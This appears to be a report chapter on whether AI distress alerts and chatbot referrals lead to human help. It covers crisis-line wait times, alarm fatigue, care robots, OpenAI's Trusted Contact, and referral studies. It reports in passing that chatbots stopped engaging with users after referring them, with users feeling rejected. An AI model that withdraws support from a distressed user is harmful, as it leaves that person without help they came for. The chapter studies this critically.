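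The US government has repealed a rule that would have required nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site around the clock and to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Homes now need a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day, according to PALTmed's *CMS Reverses Long Term Care Minimum Staffing Rule*. An alert at 3 a.m. may therefore reach a nurse aide, who can sit with a resident but can't change her medication. The health department, HHS (2025), defended the repeal by saying the rule put a disproportionate burden on homes, especially rural and tribal ones, and threatened patients' access to care. The department has a point, since homes that can't find enough nurses might close, leaving no staff to respond to residents.

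People living at home usually have no carer on duty at night. Tanner's *Elderly Paying the Price for America's Home Care Workers Leaving* cites a survey of American local ageing agencies in which 89 per cent said staff shortages had reduced care visits for some older adults. A system that detects distress in one of these homes has to alert a relative, a call centre or the emergency services.

### How long crisis lines take to answer

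Crisis lines publish better figures on response times than care homes, because their phone systems time every contact. The American line, 988, is a network of more than 200 centres. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, covers the line's performance from July 2022 to September 2025. Each month, the average time to answer a call was between 31 and 39 seconds. Monthly averages ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts, and from 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes for online chats.

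Phone callers therefore get a quick answer on average, even though monthly calls rose by 87 per cent over the period. But that average covers only answered calls. Counsellors answered about 90 per cent of the 460,264 calls in September 2025, so roughly 46,000 callers disconnected before anyone answered. Some had changed their minds, and some had technical trouble. Answer rates that month ranged from about 57 per cent in one state to 100 per cent in another.

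Counsellors are slower to answer texts and chats, partly because those conversations last longer. Some states also don't staff these services at night. This is a problem for chatbots that refer people to 988, because someone typing to a chatbot at 3 a.m. would probably rather text than phone, and texters have at times waited many minutes. A caller who waits two minutes, or a texter who waits five, generally goes to a national backup centre, where staff know less about local services. People who ask for help in Spanish have no backup centre and stay in the queue.

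More staff and better routing can shorten the wait. In Alabama, the average time to answer fell from 46 seconds in July 2022 to 17 seconds in June 2026, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). Over the same period, the share of contacts that the state's own centres answered rose from 68 to 93 per cent. But demand keeps growing. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports that contacts rose 23 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, and KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts in March 2026 were 15 per cent above a year earlier.

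In Britain, Samaritans' *Making our listening services the best they can be* (2025) says that volunteers usually answer within minutes but that callers may wait much longer in the middle of the night. A chatbot's user is also least likely to have a friend awake then. The charity wants nobody to wait more than five minutes. It has about 23,000 volunteers and finds the middle of the night the hardest shift to fill, so it announced a trial, planned for early 2026, in which 120 volunteers would take calls from home.

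Chatbots could add a great deal to this demand. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a tenth of them followed a referral, the world's crisis lines would receive 120,000 extra contacts a week. In September 2025, 988 received about 157,000 contacts a week. It would get only some of the extra contacts, because ChatGPT's users live worldwide. But a company that made its referrals much more persuasive without warning the crisis lines could lengthen the wait for everybody.

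### One carer and a queue

A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly waits grow. Suppose one carer covers a floor at night and spends five minutes on an average alert, including the walk. She can then handle 12 alerts an hour if she never stops. Suppose also that alerts arrive at random, that the length of her visits varies (many are short and a few are long), and that she answers alerts in order. The average time from an alert to the end of the visit is then:

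mean time to completion = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

With 6 alerts an hour, this is 1 ÷ (12 − 6), or a sixth of an hour.

| Alerts per hour | Share of the carer's time on alerts | Mean time to completion | Of which waiting for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 58% | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |

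At 10 alerts an hour, the carer has only ten spare minutes in each hour, so she takes a long time to clear the backlog when alerts come close together, as when three arrive within two minutes. A manager might miss these delays because the timesheet shows spare time every hour. One more alert an hour doubles the average time from an alert's arrival to its completion.

A home that wants faster responses should therefore try to reduce false alarms before it buys a more advanced sensor. Suppose that 6 of the 10 hourly alerts are false. Halving these would leave the carer with 7 alerts an hour and cut the mean time from 30 minutes to 12. A more informative message that saved her 30 seconds on every visit would cut it only to 18 minutes. A new feature that detected one more genuine problem an hour would raise it from 30 minutes to 60, so residents whose distress the old system already detected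 would wait twice as long.

Adding a second carer does more than any of these. Two carers sharing 10 alerts an hour would deal with each in about six minutes on average. In the earlier example, a home buys robots and cuts one of its two night posts. That would raise the average response time from about six minutes to 30, unless the robots also reduced the number of alerts.

The model also shows that the time a carer spends comforting one resident delays help for the next, which is a problem for people who want machines to fetch a human because humans give better comfort. If the carer has 6 alerts an hour and stays for seven minutes on average instead of five, the mean time to completion rises from 10 minutes to 23. A conscientious carer who knows that three people are waiting will cut the conversation short, so the woman gets a visit but not much company. Crisis lines face the same trade-off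 when longer text conversations delay the next answer.

Real nights are mostly harder than the model assumes. Alerts come in clusters, because one resident's shouting wakes her neighbours. Carers also have to give medication and turn people, and they can't leave someone halfway through a wash. On the other hand, they don't answer alerts strictly in order, since a good carer attends to a fall before a cough, and a false alarm may take only a minute. The exact figures matter less than the steep rise in waiting times as a carer approaches full capacity.

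### Alarm fatigue

One assumption of the model is that repeated false alarms do not slow the carer's response. Hospital studies suggest that nurses learn to discount alarms that rarely signal a real problem.

For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide, Localio and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children to measure how quickly the nurses responded to alarms. The children's monitors sounded when a reading, such as heart rate, went outside its limits. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms called for any action. When an alarm sounded while the nurse was out of the room, the median response time was 10.4 minutes.

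The nurses were discriminating between alarms, so a ten-minute response was not necessarily negligent. They responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in a median of 1.2 minutes. They came in 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm for the same child had required action, compared with 10.7 otherwise. Nurses with less than a year's experience came faster than the others, which fits the idea that nurses learn to wait. Response times also lengthened over a shift, from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth.

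Tiredness or a heavy workload could explain some of that last result, and the study was not randomised. A monitor on a sick child also differs from a microphone in a care home. But the pattern resembles the "alarm competence" of the Swedish care workers whom Iversen and colleagues filmed. A nurse can reasonably ignore an alarm that is wrong 199 times in 200, but doing so harms the patient whose alarm is real.

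False alarms therefore delay help both by keeping the carer busy and by leading her to assume that alerts can wait. She is especially likely to assume this about distress alerts. A heart rhythm alarm means that someone may die within minutes, whereas a crying alert means that someone is unhappy, and she may have heard that resident cry every night this month. Training staff to take alerts more seriously won't help much while most alerts are false. Giving urgent and non-urgent alerts different sounds might help, if the system classifies them correctly.

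### Replacing the night round

A system that wakes nobody and sends carers only where they are needed should save time, and homes in the Dorset trial cut their scheduled checks on that basis. The saving depends on the number of alerts. Suppose a home with 40 residents makes three rounds a night, at three minutes a room, which takes six hours of staff time. If the home stops the rounds and each alert takes five minutes, 72 alerts a night would take as long as the rounds did. One false alarm per resident per night would use up more than half of the time saved.

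Even at the break-even point, the night would be harder to staff. A carer can postpone a round for 15 minutes when someone falls, but an alert is useful only if she responds soon. Over a ten-hour night, 72 alerts come to about 7 an hour, which would take up 60 per cent of one carer's time with work she can't schedule. A home could therefore cut its total hours of night work and still leave residents waiting longer for help. Managers most need to know the number of false alarms per carer per night, which is rarely published, but any home with such a system could calculate it from its alert log and care notes.

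The clearest likely benefit for residents is better sleep, but there is also a little evidence on falls. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports that falls at night decreased by 7 per cent in Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots. The robots included bed sensors, lifting equipment and other devices, so night monitoring may not have caused the decrease.

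Homes can also drop rounds for residents who sleep soundly and can shout for help, while keeping them for those who lie awake in silence.

### Check-in calls and dolls in South Korea

Sensors in care homes change the work of staff who are already in the building. In South Korea, services for older people who live alone create work for social workers across a district, who have to travel to the person.

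Jo and colleagues found that CareCall took over some of the work of routine check-in calls, which public health staff could not have made to so many people. But it also made new work for the teleoperators, who had to read the logs and deal with users' requests for social services. A service that chatted less would probably have led to fewer of these requests, but it would also have given users less companionship.

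How much time automated calls save carers depends largely on how many people don't answer, because staff may then have to visit. In Yangcheon-gu, staff go to the home after three unanswered calls. Suppose a district calls 500 people once a week. If staff made the calls themselves at five minutes each, they would need about 42 hours a week. If software makes the calls and 4 per cent of people don't pick up, staff make 20 visits, which take 15 hours at 45 minutes each. This saves 27 hours a week, but if the share who don't pick up rises to 12 per cent, perhaps because people tire of the software, the visits take 45 hours and the saving disappears.

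Companion dolls can also send alerts. South Korean dolls such as Hyodol can notify social workers when they detect no movement for a long time, so a doll that a user has put away in a cupboard may prompt a visit. Someone also has to set up the dolls, explain them and get them repaired. Busan's sensor project kept a weekly phone call from welfare staff, so the technology added to human work rather than replacing it. This costs more, but staff who speak to someone every week are better able to tell an emergency from a fault such as a flat battery.

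### Robots and staffing in Japanese nursing homes

If machines took over lifting, fetching and record-keeping, carers might have more time to sit with people. Japan has tried harder than most countries to make this happen. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites an official estimate that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The government's definition of a care robot includes lifting aids, walking aids, monitoring systems and communication robots such as Paro.

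Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed Japanese homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. The survey covered 265 homes, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. Homes that adopted more robots employed more people and kept them longer. They also used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which people get when nobody turns them often enough. The link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots. Homes had 7.7 of these on average in 2020, and doubling the number was associated with a 3 per cent rise in care staff, or about 1.2 people, according to the three economists' research brief for the Cato Institute. Robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

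These findings are associations. Following the same homes over time rules out fixed differences between them, such as location, as an explanation, but not other changes that happened over the same period. A capable new manager might buy sensors, treat staff better and stop tying residents to chairs, all within the same two years. A home with growing income could afford both robots and carers, and homes with more monitoring robots did have higher revenue and longer waiting lists. The pandemic also began between the two surveys, and some homes coped with it better than others.

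More staff doesn't necessarily mean more time for each resident, either. Homes with more monitoring robots also cared for more residents, so the 1.2 extra carers may have had extra people to look after. Lee and colleagues report that robots shifted carers' effort towards "human touch" tasks, as supporters of care robots hope. But the surveys didn't measure how long residents waited after calling for help.

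Eggleston and colleagues used a natural experiment to estimate how care robots affect staffing. From 2015, some Japanese prefectures subsidised the robots and others did not, which gave some homes a reason to buy them regardless of how well the homes were run. Comparing homes by the subsidy available should therefore isolate the robots' effect. Using 2017 data on about 860 homes, the researchers estimated that adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and nurses by 39 per cent, and made it easier to keep staff, according to Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. All the growth was in staff on flexible contracts, often part-time.

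The fairly simple robots of 2017 seem unlikely to have led a home to employ a quarter more people. The method works only if the subsidies affected staffing through robots alone, but the money came from a fund that prefectures could also spend on other improvements to care, so a generous prefecture may have helped its homes in several ways. Eggleston and colleagues reply that prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar beforehand. An earlier version of the research, which Stanford HAI described for a seminar, used the same method and found little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. The same method gave such different results that neither deserves much confidence. The safest conclusion is that robots did not cause Japanese homes to shed carers on a large scale.

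### Robots that need looking after

Studies that watched staff at work are less encouraging than the surveys. In a 2024 review, *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, Trainum, Liu and colleagues note that robots reduced workload in very few studies. They cite an earlier review of 69 studies, 27 of which used robots that staff had to operate. Nurses in the studies Trainum and colleagues reviewed wanted help with physically demanding work, but disagreed about whether robots should do social tasks.

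A German care provider, the Evangelische Heimstiftung, has been trying out a talking robot called Navel in two homes since late 2023. It addresses residents by name and remembers parts of earlier conversations, and many residents enjoyed it. But it could not move around by itself, and most residents needed help to use it, so a member of staff started each session and stayed for the 10 to 30 minutes it lasted. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), the pilot did not measurably reduce workload, and staff often needed extra time. This finding is more credible because the federation represents the robot industry.

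In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes seeing the same thing over a longer period in a Japanese care home. The home tried Paro, Pepper and a lifting robot. Carers gave up on the lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. One resident kept trying to strip the fur off Paro and another refused to go to bed without it, so staff had to supervise them. When Pepper led exercise sessions, a carer stood beside it and copied its movements to get residents to join in. Wright concluded that looking after the robots took time that carers would otherwise have spent talking to residents.

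Wright studied only one home, and newer robots may need less help. A robot that drove itself to a resident's room and understood her at the first attempt would remove much of the extra work in both cases. Nurses seem open to using robots. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert had 30 nurses in Berlin try a robot that fetched drinks and other items. Most rated it useful and wanted to use it. But they tried it for about 90 minutes in a laboratory, with each other as patients, and the researchers didn't measure whether it saved time.

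These studies weaken a common argument that companion robots relieve staff who have no time to comfort people. A robot that needs a carer beside it can't help when the carer is busy. Carers could leave the cheap robot cats in Cornwall on someone's lap, so the cats did better in this respect than machines costing many times as much. A bed sensor also works without a carer present, but someone has to respond to its alerts.

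### The work left for people

The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983) for managing one's own feelings as part of a paid job. Her best-known example was flight attendants, who had to stay warm towards rude passengers. A night carer does something similar when she sits down with a frightened resident for the fourth time and keeps the impatience out of her voice.

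Supporters of automation expect carers to welcome spending more time responding to distress and less on other tasks. Many people take up care because they like looking after others, and laundry and paperwork keep them from it. Physical strain also drives people out of the job. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 14.3 per cent of care workers who had left their jobs gave back pain as a reason. A lifting aid that prevented some of that pain would help a care home keep more of its experienced carers, who could then answer alerts.

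But routine tasks also give carers a rest. On a scheduled round, a carer finds most people asleep. If accurate sensors replace the round, nearly everyone she visits will be crying, confused or in pain. The more accurate the sensors are, the more exhausting each visit will be on average. Folding towels at night may be dull, but it gives her time to recover from one conversation before the next.

Crisis line work is already almost entirely of this kind. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories GAO interviewed said they had trouble recruiting or keeping 988 staff, and gave reasons including high stress, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours. If chatbots handled callers who are merely lonely and passed on only those in danger, counsellors would take fewer calls, but hardly any would be easy. They might well need shorter shifts, which would use up some of the time saved.

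In the Japanese surveys, by contrast, homes with more robots kept their staff longer. Lifting aids and sensors may have made the job less physically demanding without making it more stressful, or the homes may already have been better employers. Nobody seems to have compared carers' exhaustion before and after alerts replaced their rounds, although a questionnaire and a year's sickness records would allow a partial comparison.

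After an earthquake and floods in the Noto region of Japan, researchers tried to comfort carers by putting LOVOT robots in the staff areas of two care facilities for two separate fortnights. Most of the 49 staff in the analysis had suffered damage to their own homes or families. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (2026) reports no measurable change in their wellbeing or quality of life. The study was small and had no separate comparison group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even if the robots did help, they wouldn't shorten the queue of alerts as another carer on the shift would.

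## Whether alerts and referrals bring help

An alert helps only if a carer receives it, takes it seriously, has time to respond and reaches the person in distress. A referral helps only if the user follows it up. AI companies have published very little about how often these things happen. Most of the useful evidence comes from simpler systems that referred people to crisis services or alerted clinicians to patients who might be in danger.

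### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names one adult in the settings, such as a friend or relative. That person receives an invitation describing the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can name someone else.

When OpenAI's automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch with that person herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. Meanwhile, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or in the app, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying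 way and asking the contact to check in. The message links to advice on how to do so and contains nothing from the chat itself.

Several of the objections to Samaritans Radar do not apply to the feature, because the user agrees in advance, chooses the recipient and gets a warning before any message goes out. Human review should also remove many of the false alarms that an automated detector would produce among hundreds of millions of users.

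These protections make the alert slower and less informative. An hour may be too long if someone is about to harm themselves, and a contact may sleep through a message sent at 3 a.m. A contact who learns only that self-harm "came up" also knows less than a night nurse whose alert includes the day's care notes. A user determined to keep a plan secret can remove their contact at any time, which turns the feature off.

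### Few people may know about it

In September 2026, NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out whether ChatGPT tells users about the feature. She had never seen it mentioned, nor had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then created an account. The app asked her to choose a voice but didn't suggest naming a contact. When she asked about the feature, the bot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted that it was a ChatGPT feature.

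The colleague was talking to the bot aloud, and OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work by voice, which may be why the bot said it didn't have the feature. The lack of any mention of it at sign-up is more worrying. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" recommend the feature to someone who is typing and seems suicidal, but a contact invited at that point can't help that night if they take two days to accept.

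Clinicians who spoke to NPR had mixed views. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People who had struggled with suicidal thoughts told her organisation's focus groups that they wanted something like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly.

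Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the contact feature would suit people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Those who feel they are a burden may not want to name anybody. She also pointed out that a trained clinician helps a patient work out who the right contact is. She still considered the feature another chance to connect someone with human support.

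OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and no later figures on enrolment or outcomes seem to have appeared. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. OpenAI hasn't said which figures the report will contain. The law enforcement referrals concerned possible violence, so they don't measure how often Trusted Contact brings help to someone at risk of suicide.

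### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of the parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Five months after the launch, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families", which is as vague as "good adoption".

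Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that no alerts arrived when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that teenagers shouldn't use the product for now (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

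Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. OpenAI may have a point, because a system that looks for warning signs building up over time might treat a new test account, which has no history, differently from the account of a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year. But some real teenagers are new users too, and the testers did not rely on hints. If the alerts worked half the time and each account were an independent test, a set of twelve accounts would produce no alerts only about once in 4,000 tries.

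Failing to send an alert can be worse than having no alert system. Parents who have linked the accounts may take silence to mean that all is well, and not ask how things are going when they otherwise would have.

### When a referral feels like rejection

Most users have no linked parent and probably no trusted contact. For them, escalation usually means the chatbot suggests a helpline or a doctor, and sometimes declines to discuss the subject further. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience this. They surveyed 32 Americans who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed 16 of these people at length.

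One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped engaging with him, and said "I felt like I was losing a friend". He later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

Other users remained unconvinced. One, who had been chatting about how alcohol affected him as he aged, felt "infantilized" when the bot told him to see a doctor, as if he hadn't known he could. A disabled woman was reluctant to call 988 because she feared that police might turn up and thought the line had checked her location before. She used chatbots partly to save her limited energy for the people she could see, and she found the suggestion to take a walk outside worse than useless.

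A mental health worker warned that a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". This is a serious risk for AI designed to bring in a person first. If the chatbot withdraws when it refers a user to someone else, she loses one source of support before gaining another, and she may never gain the second.

The mental health workers still generally supported referring people to human care, because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable in a crisis. Tang and colleagues showed both groups examples of refusals and asked them to rate the effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07, almost exactly neutral, for long-term effects. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people tend to describe bad experiences, and the raters could only guess at long-term effects.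 The man who came to appreciate his referral shows that annoyance at the time doesn't prove a referral was wrong, but the study is too small to show how common his experience is.

Participants mostly wanted chatbots to still refer people, but differently. They suggested that a chatbot ask what the user means before assuming the worst, blame its own limits instead of the user, stay in the conversation, and offer options the user could realistically take up.

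### Asking people why they won't call

Koko, an online platform where people help one another with stressful situations, had already tested a simple response to users' reluctance. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes the 2017 trial, which randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the platform. Software, with human moderators for uncertain cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis.

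Both versions of Koko showed people in this group a list of crisis services. One version then asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only about 22 per cent answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not using the services and could tap one to read a short reply.

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users who chose it |
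|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53% |
| Don't want police called | 43% |
| Thoughts too intense | 31% |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% |
| Don't have a phone | 14% |

For example, someone afraid of the police was told that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. This might not have reassured the woman in Tang's study enough, but it at least addressed her reason for not calling.

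Koko later asked people whether they had tried any of the services, and they typically answered about 11 hours after first seeing the list. Of those who replied, 48.9 per cent in the group with the extra questions said they had, compared with 39.8 per cent in the other group.

Only 41 per cent of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had used no crisis service, the figures would be 20.5 and 16.1 per cent, or one more person for every 23. People at high risk were slightly less likely to reply. One of the three researchers was a co-founder of Koko. The trial relied on people's own reports, and "trying" a service could mean anything from a long conversation to opening a link. About 41 per cent of those who had told Koko they weren't in a crisis later reported using a crisis service. They may have hidden how bad they felt, or only looked at a website.

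Even with these doubts, the trial is good evidence that a few sentences can make a referral more effective. It is less clear which sentences helped. Reading more of the replies did not make people more likely to use a service, so asking them to think about whether they would call may have been enough. In both groups, people were roughly three times as likely to report using a text line as a suicide hotline, so a chatbot that shows only a phone number is probably offering the less popular option.

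The result supports the bridge conversation that Ajmani and colleagues proposed, in which a chatbot helps someone prepare to seek human help. But half of those who answered the follow-up had still not used any service after the brief exchange. The trial did not measure whether people later felt better or were safer.

### Alerts to doctors

When an alert goes to a clinician, the patient doesn't have to take the first step, but the clinician can ignore it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of presenting the same alert at three types of neurology clinic in Tennessee. A model used each patient's medical records to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The study randomly assigned 596 appointments where the estimate was at least 2 per cent to either a pop-up that interrupted the clinician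 or a small notice in the patient's on-screen summary.

Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42 per cent of appointments when a warning appeared as a pop-up, and in 4 per cent when the same warning appeared in a notice they could easily miss or put off. Busy staff may therefore rarely act on an alert designed not to interrupt them.

Clinicians may decide to ask a patient about suicide and then not do it. After the pop-up, they recorded an assessment in only 22 per cent of appointments, though some may have asked without writing it down. In the same clinics a year earlier, the figure for similar patients was 8 per cent, so the pop-up probably led to more assessments. But 71 clinicians received 289 pop-ups between them over six months, or about four each. Clinicians who saw four a day might soon learn to dismiss them, as nurses learn to discount monitor alarms.

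The trial can't show whether the alerts prevented any harm, because the researchers found no recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or related hospital visits in either group during the following month. The model's average risk estimate was a little over 3 per cent, which implies about 20 attempts across the 596 appointments, so either the model greatly overestimated the danger in these clinics or the records missed some attempts. The 42 per cent measures what doctors did, and it could have been the same even if no patient had been in danger.

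### What happened to American veterans

A US Department of Veterans Affairs programme offers better evidence on health. Since 2017, its REACH VET model has searched patients' records each month and flagged the 0.1 per cent at highest risk of suicide at each facility. A coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support. That support may include a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do and whom they will contact in a crisis.

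Such a programme is hard to evaluate by comparing patients before and after the flag, because the model flags people at an especially bad time and many would improve anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, made three comparisons in data from 173,313 patients to address this.

The researchers compared the six months before and after each flag. The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among flagged patients and by 4 points among patients whose risk was just too low for the programme, a difference of 6 points. When the researchers ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the equivalent difference was already 4 points. The programme therefore appeared to reduce the share by 2 points, or by 5 points after they adjusted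 for age and sex. That is a surprisingly large change for such a simple adjustment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Patients in the programme also completed more appointments, about one extra for every three people over six months. They had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan. Staff who see patients more often would, if anything, record more suicide attempts, which makes the fall in recorded attempts more convincing. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and some trends already differed between the groups before the programme began.

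McCarthy and colleagues found no change in deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed more patients for up to two years and again found no association between the programme and deaths by suicide. Their two-year estimate was compatible with anything from 32 per cent fewer deaths to 24 per cent more. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 per cent difference over one year, so the programme could be saving some lives even though the study was too small to show it. They also suggest it may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods.

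Some evidence suggests that reaching people after an alert helps them. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes* (2025) reports that among people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts in a screening questionnaire, those whom staff reached afterwards had 30 per cent lower odds of reporting such thoughts again. But this was not a controlled trial, and people who pick up the phone may already be more willing to accept help.

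There is fairly good evidence that alerts and referrals increase contact with services, but much weaker evidence that they improve health. Both kinds of evidence come mainly from systems in which a clinic or crisis service was ready to respond. By contrast, a friend who receives a message from OpenAI has no training and may not know what to do next.

### Multiplying the links

Even a system that performs well at every stage can help very few people. For a feature like Trusted Contact, the share of people in danger whom help reaches is:

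share reached = share detected × share enrolled × share confirmed by a reviewer × share whose contact reaches them in time

Each share counts only the people who got through the earlier stages. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people are in danger and the system detects 90 per cent of them, or 900. If 10 per cent of those have named a contact, 90 people remain. If reviewers confirm 90 per cent of these cases, 81 remain. If 60 per cent of the contacts then reach the person in time, help reaches about 49 of the original 1,000, or about 5 per cent.

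| Change to the example | Share reached |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.9% |
| Detection rises from 90% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reviewers confirm every case | 5.4% |
| Contacts reached in time rise from 60% to 90% | 7.3% |
| Enrolment rises from 10% to 30% | 14.6% |

With enrolment at 10 per cent, even a system that never made a mistake would leave out nine people in ten. Perfecting the detector could help a company reach only five more people in every thousand, while tripling enrolment would reach almost a hundred more.

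OpenAI has published none of these four figures, so the weakest step could be a different one. The 90 per cent figure for detection is generous, as Koko's software recognised only 64 per cent of crisis posts. Enrolment may also be lower among people in danger than among all users, for the reasons Lockman gave. If only 5 per cent of them enrolled, help would reach about 2 per cent of them. But the calculation leaves out people who ring a friend themselves after ChatGPT's warning or follow its advice to call a helpline.

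Asking every new user to name a contact, as doctors' surgeries ask for an emergency contact, would be an easy way to raise enrolment. It would also give reviewers more work and cause friends more needless worry, but users could still refuse to name anyone.

More people in distress could also be reached if carers tried more than once and alerts went to more than one contact. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) reports on two studies in which worrying answers to a questionnaire prompted a call from a clinician. The clinicians reached about 70 per cent of the people they tried to call. In the study of US sailors, the first call succeeded on 18 of 55 occasions, and second and third attempts raised the total to 38. OpenAI lets each user name only one contact. If two contacts each had an independent 60 per cent chance of reaching the user in time, the chance that at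 least one would succeed would be 84 per cent. The gain would be smaller at 3 a.m., when both contacts are probably asleep.

Patients don't have to enrol in the veterans' programme, so its weak point is different. The model flags only one patient in a thousand. People in that group had died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, but they would still account for only about 3 per cent of suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* gives a similar result, with the model missing 98.1 per cent of deaths. The share of flagged patients whom staff reached rose from about 32 per cent in March 2017 to 61 per cent in December 2018, mainly because staff tried to contact far more of them. If staff reached 61 per cent of the people whose deaths the model didn't miss, they would speak to about one in every hundred patients who would otherwise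 die by suicide. Flagging 1 per cent of patients instead would include more of those at risk, but staff would have ten times as many people to call.

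## Whether the behaviour can be written as a precise rule

Low enrolment and unanswered alerts are partly the result of a vague rule. "Bring in a person first" doesn't specify how upset someone has to be, whom to bring in or what to do if nobody comes. AI developers publish documents describing how their models should treat people in distress, but they increasingly rely on the model's judgement. Legislators, who mostly ask for protocols, have started to impose duties that regulators and courts can enforce.

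### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means helping people understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them. Care includes considering the situation of anyone the model's work affects and following social and professional norms.

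Respect for agency suggests letting the woman who is crying decide whether to call a nurse, but professional norms would have a carer tell a colleague, so neither value settles the question. OpenAI gave more specific guidance in October 2025, when it changed the Spec to say that models should support users' real-world relationships and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. These goals probably still stand, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

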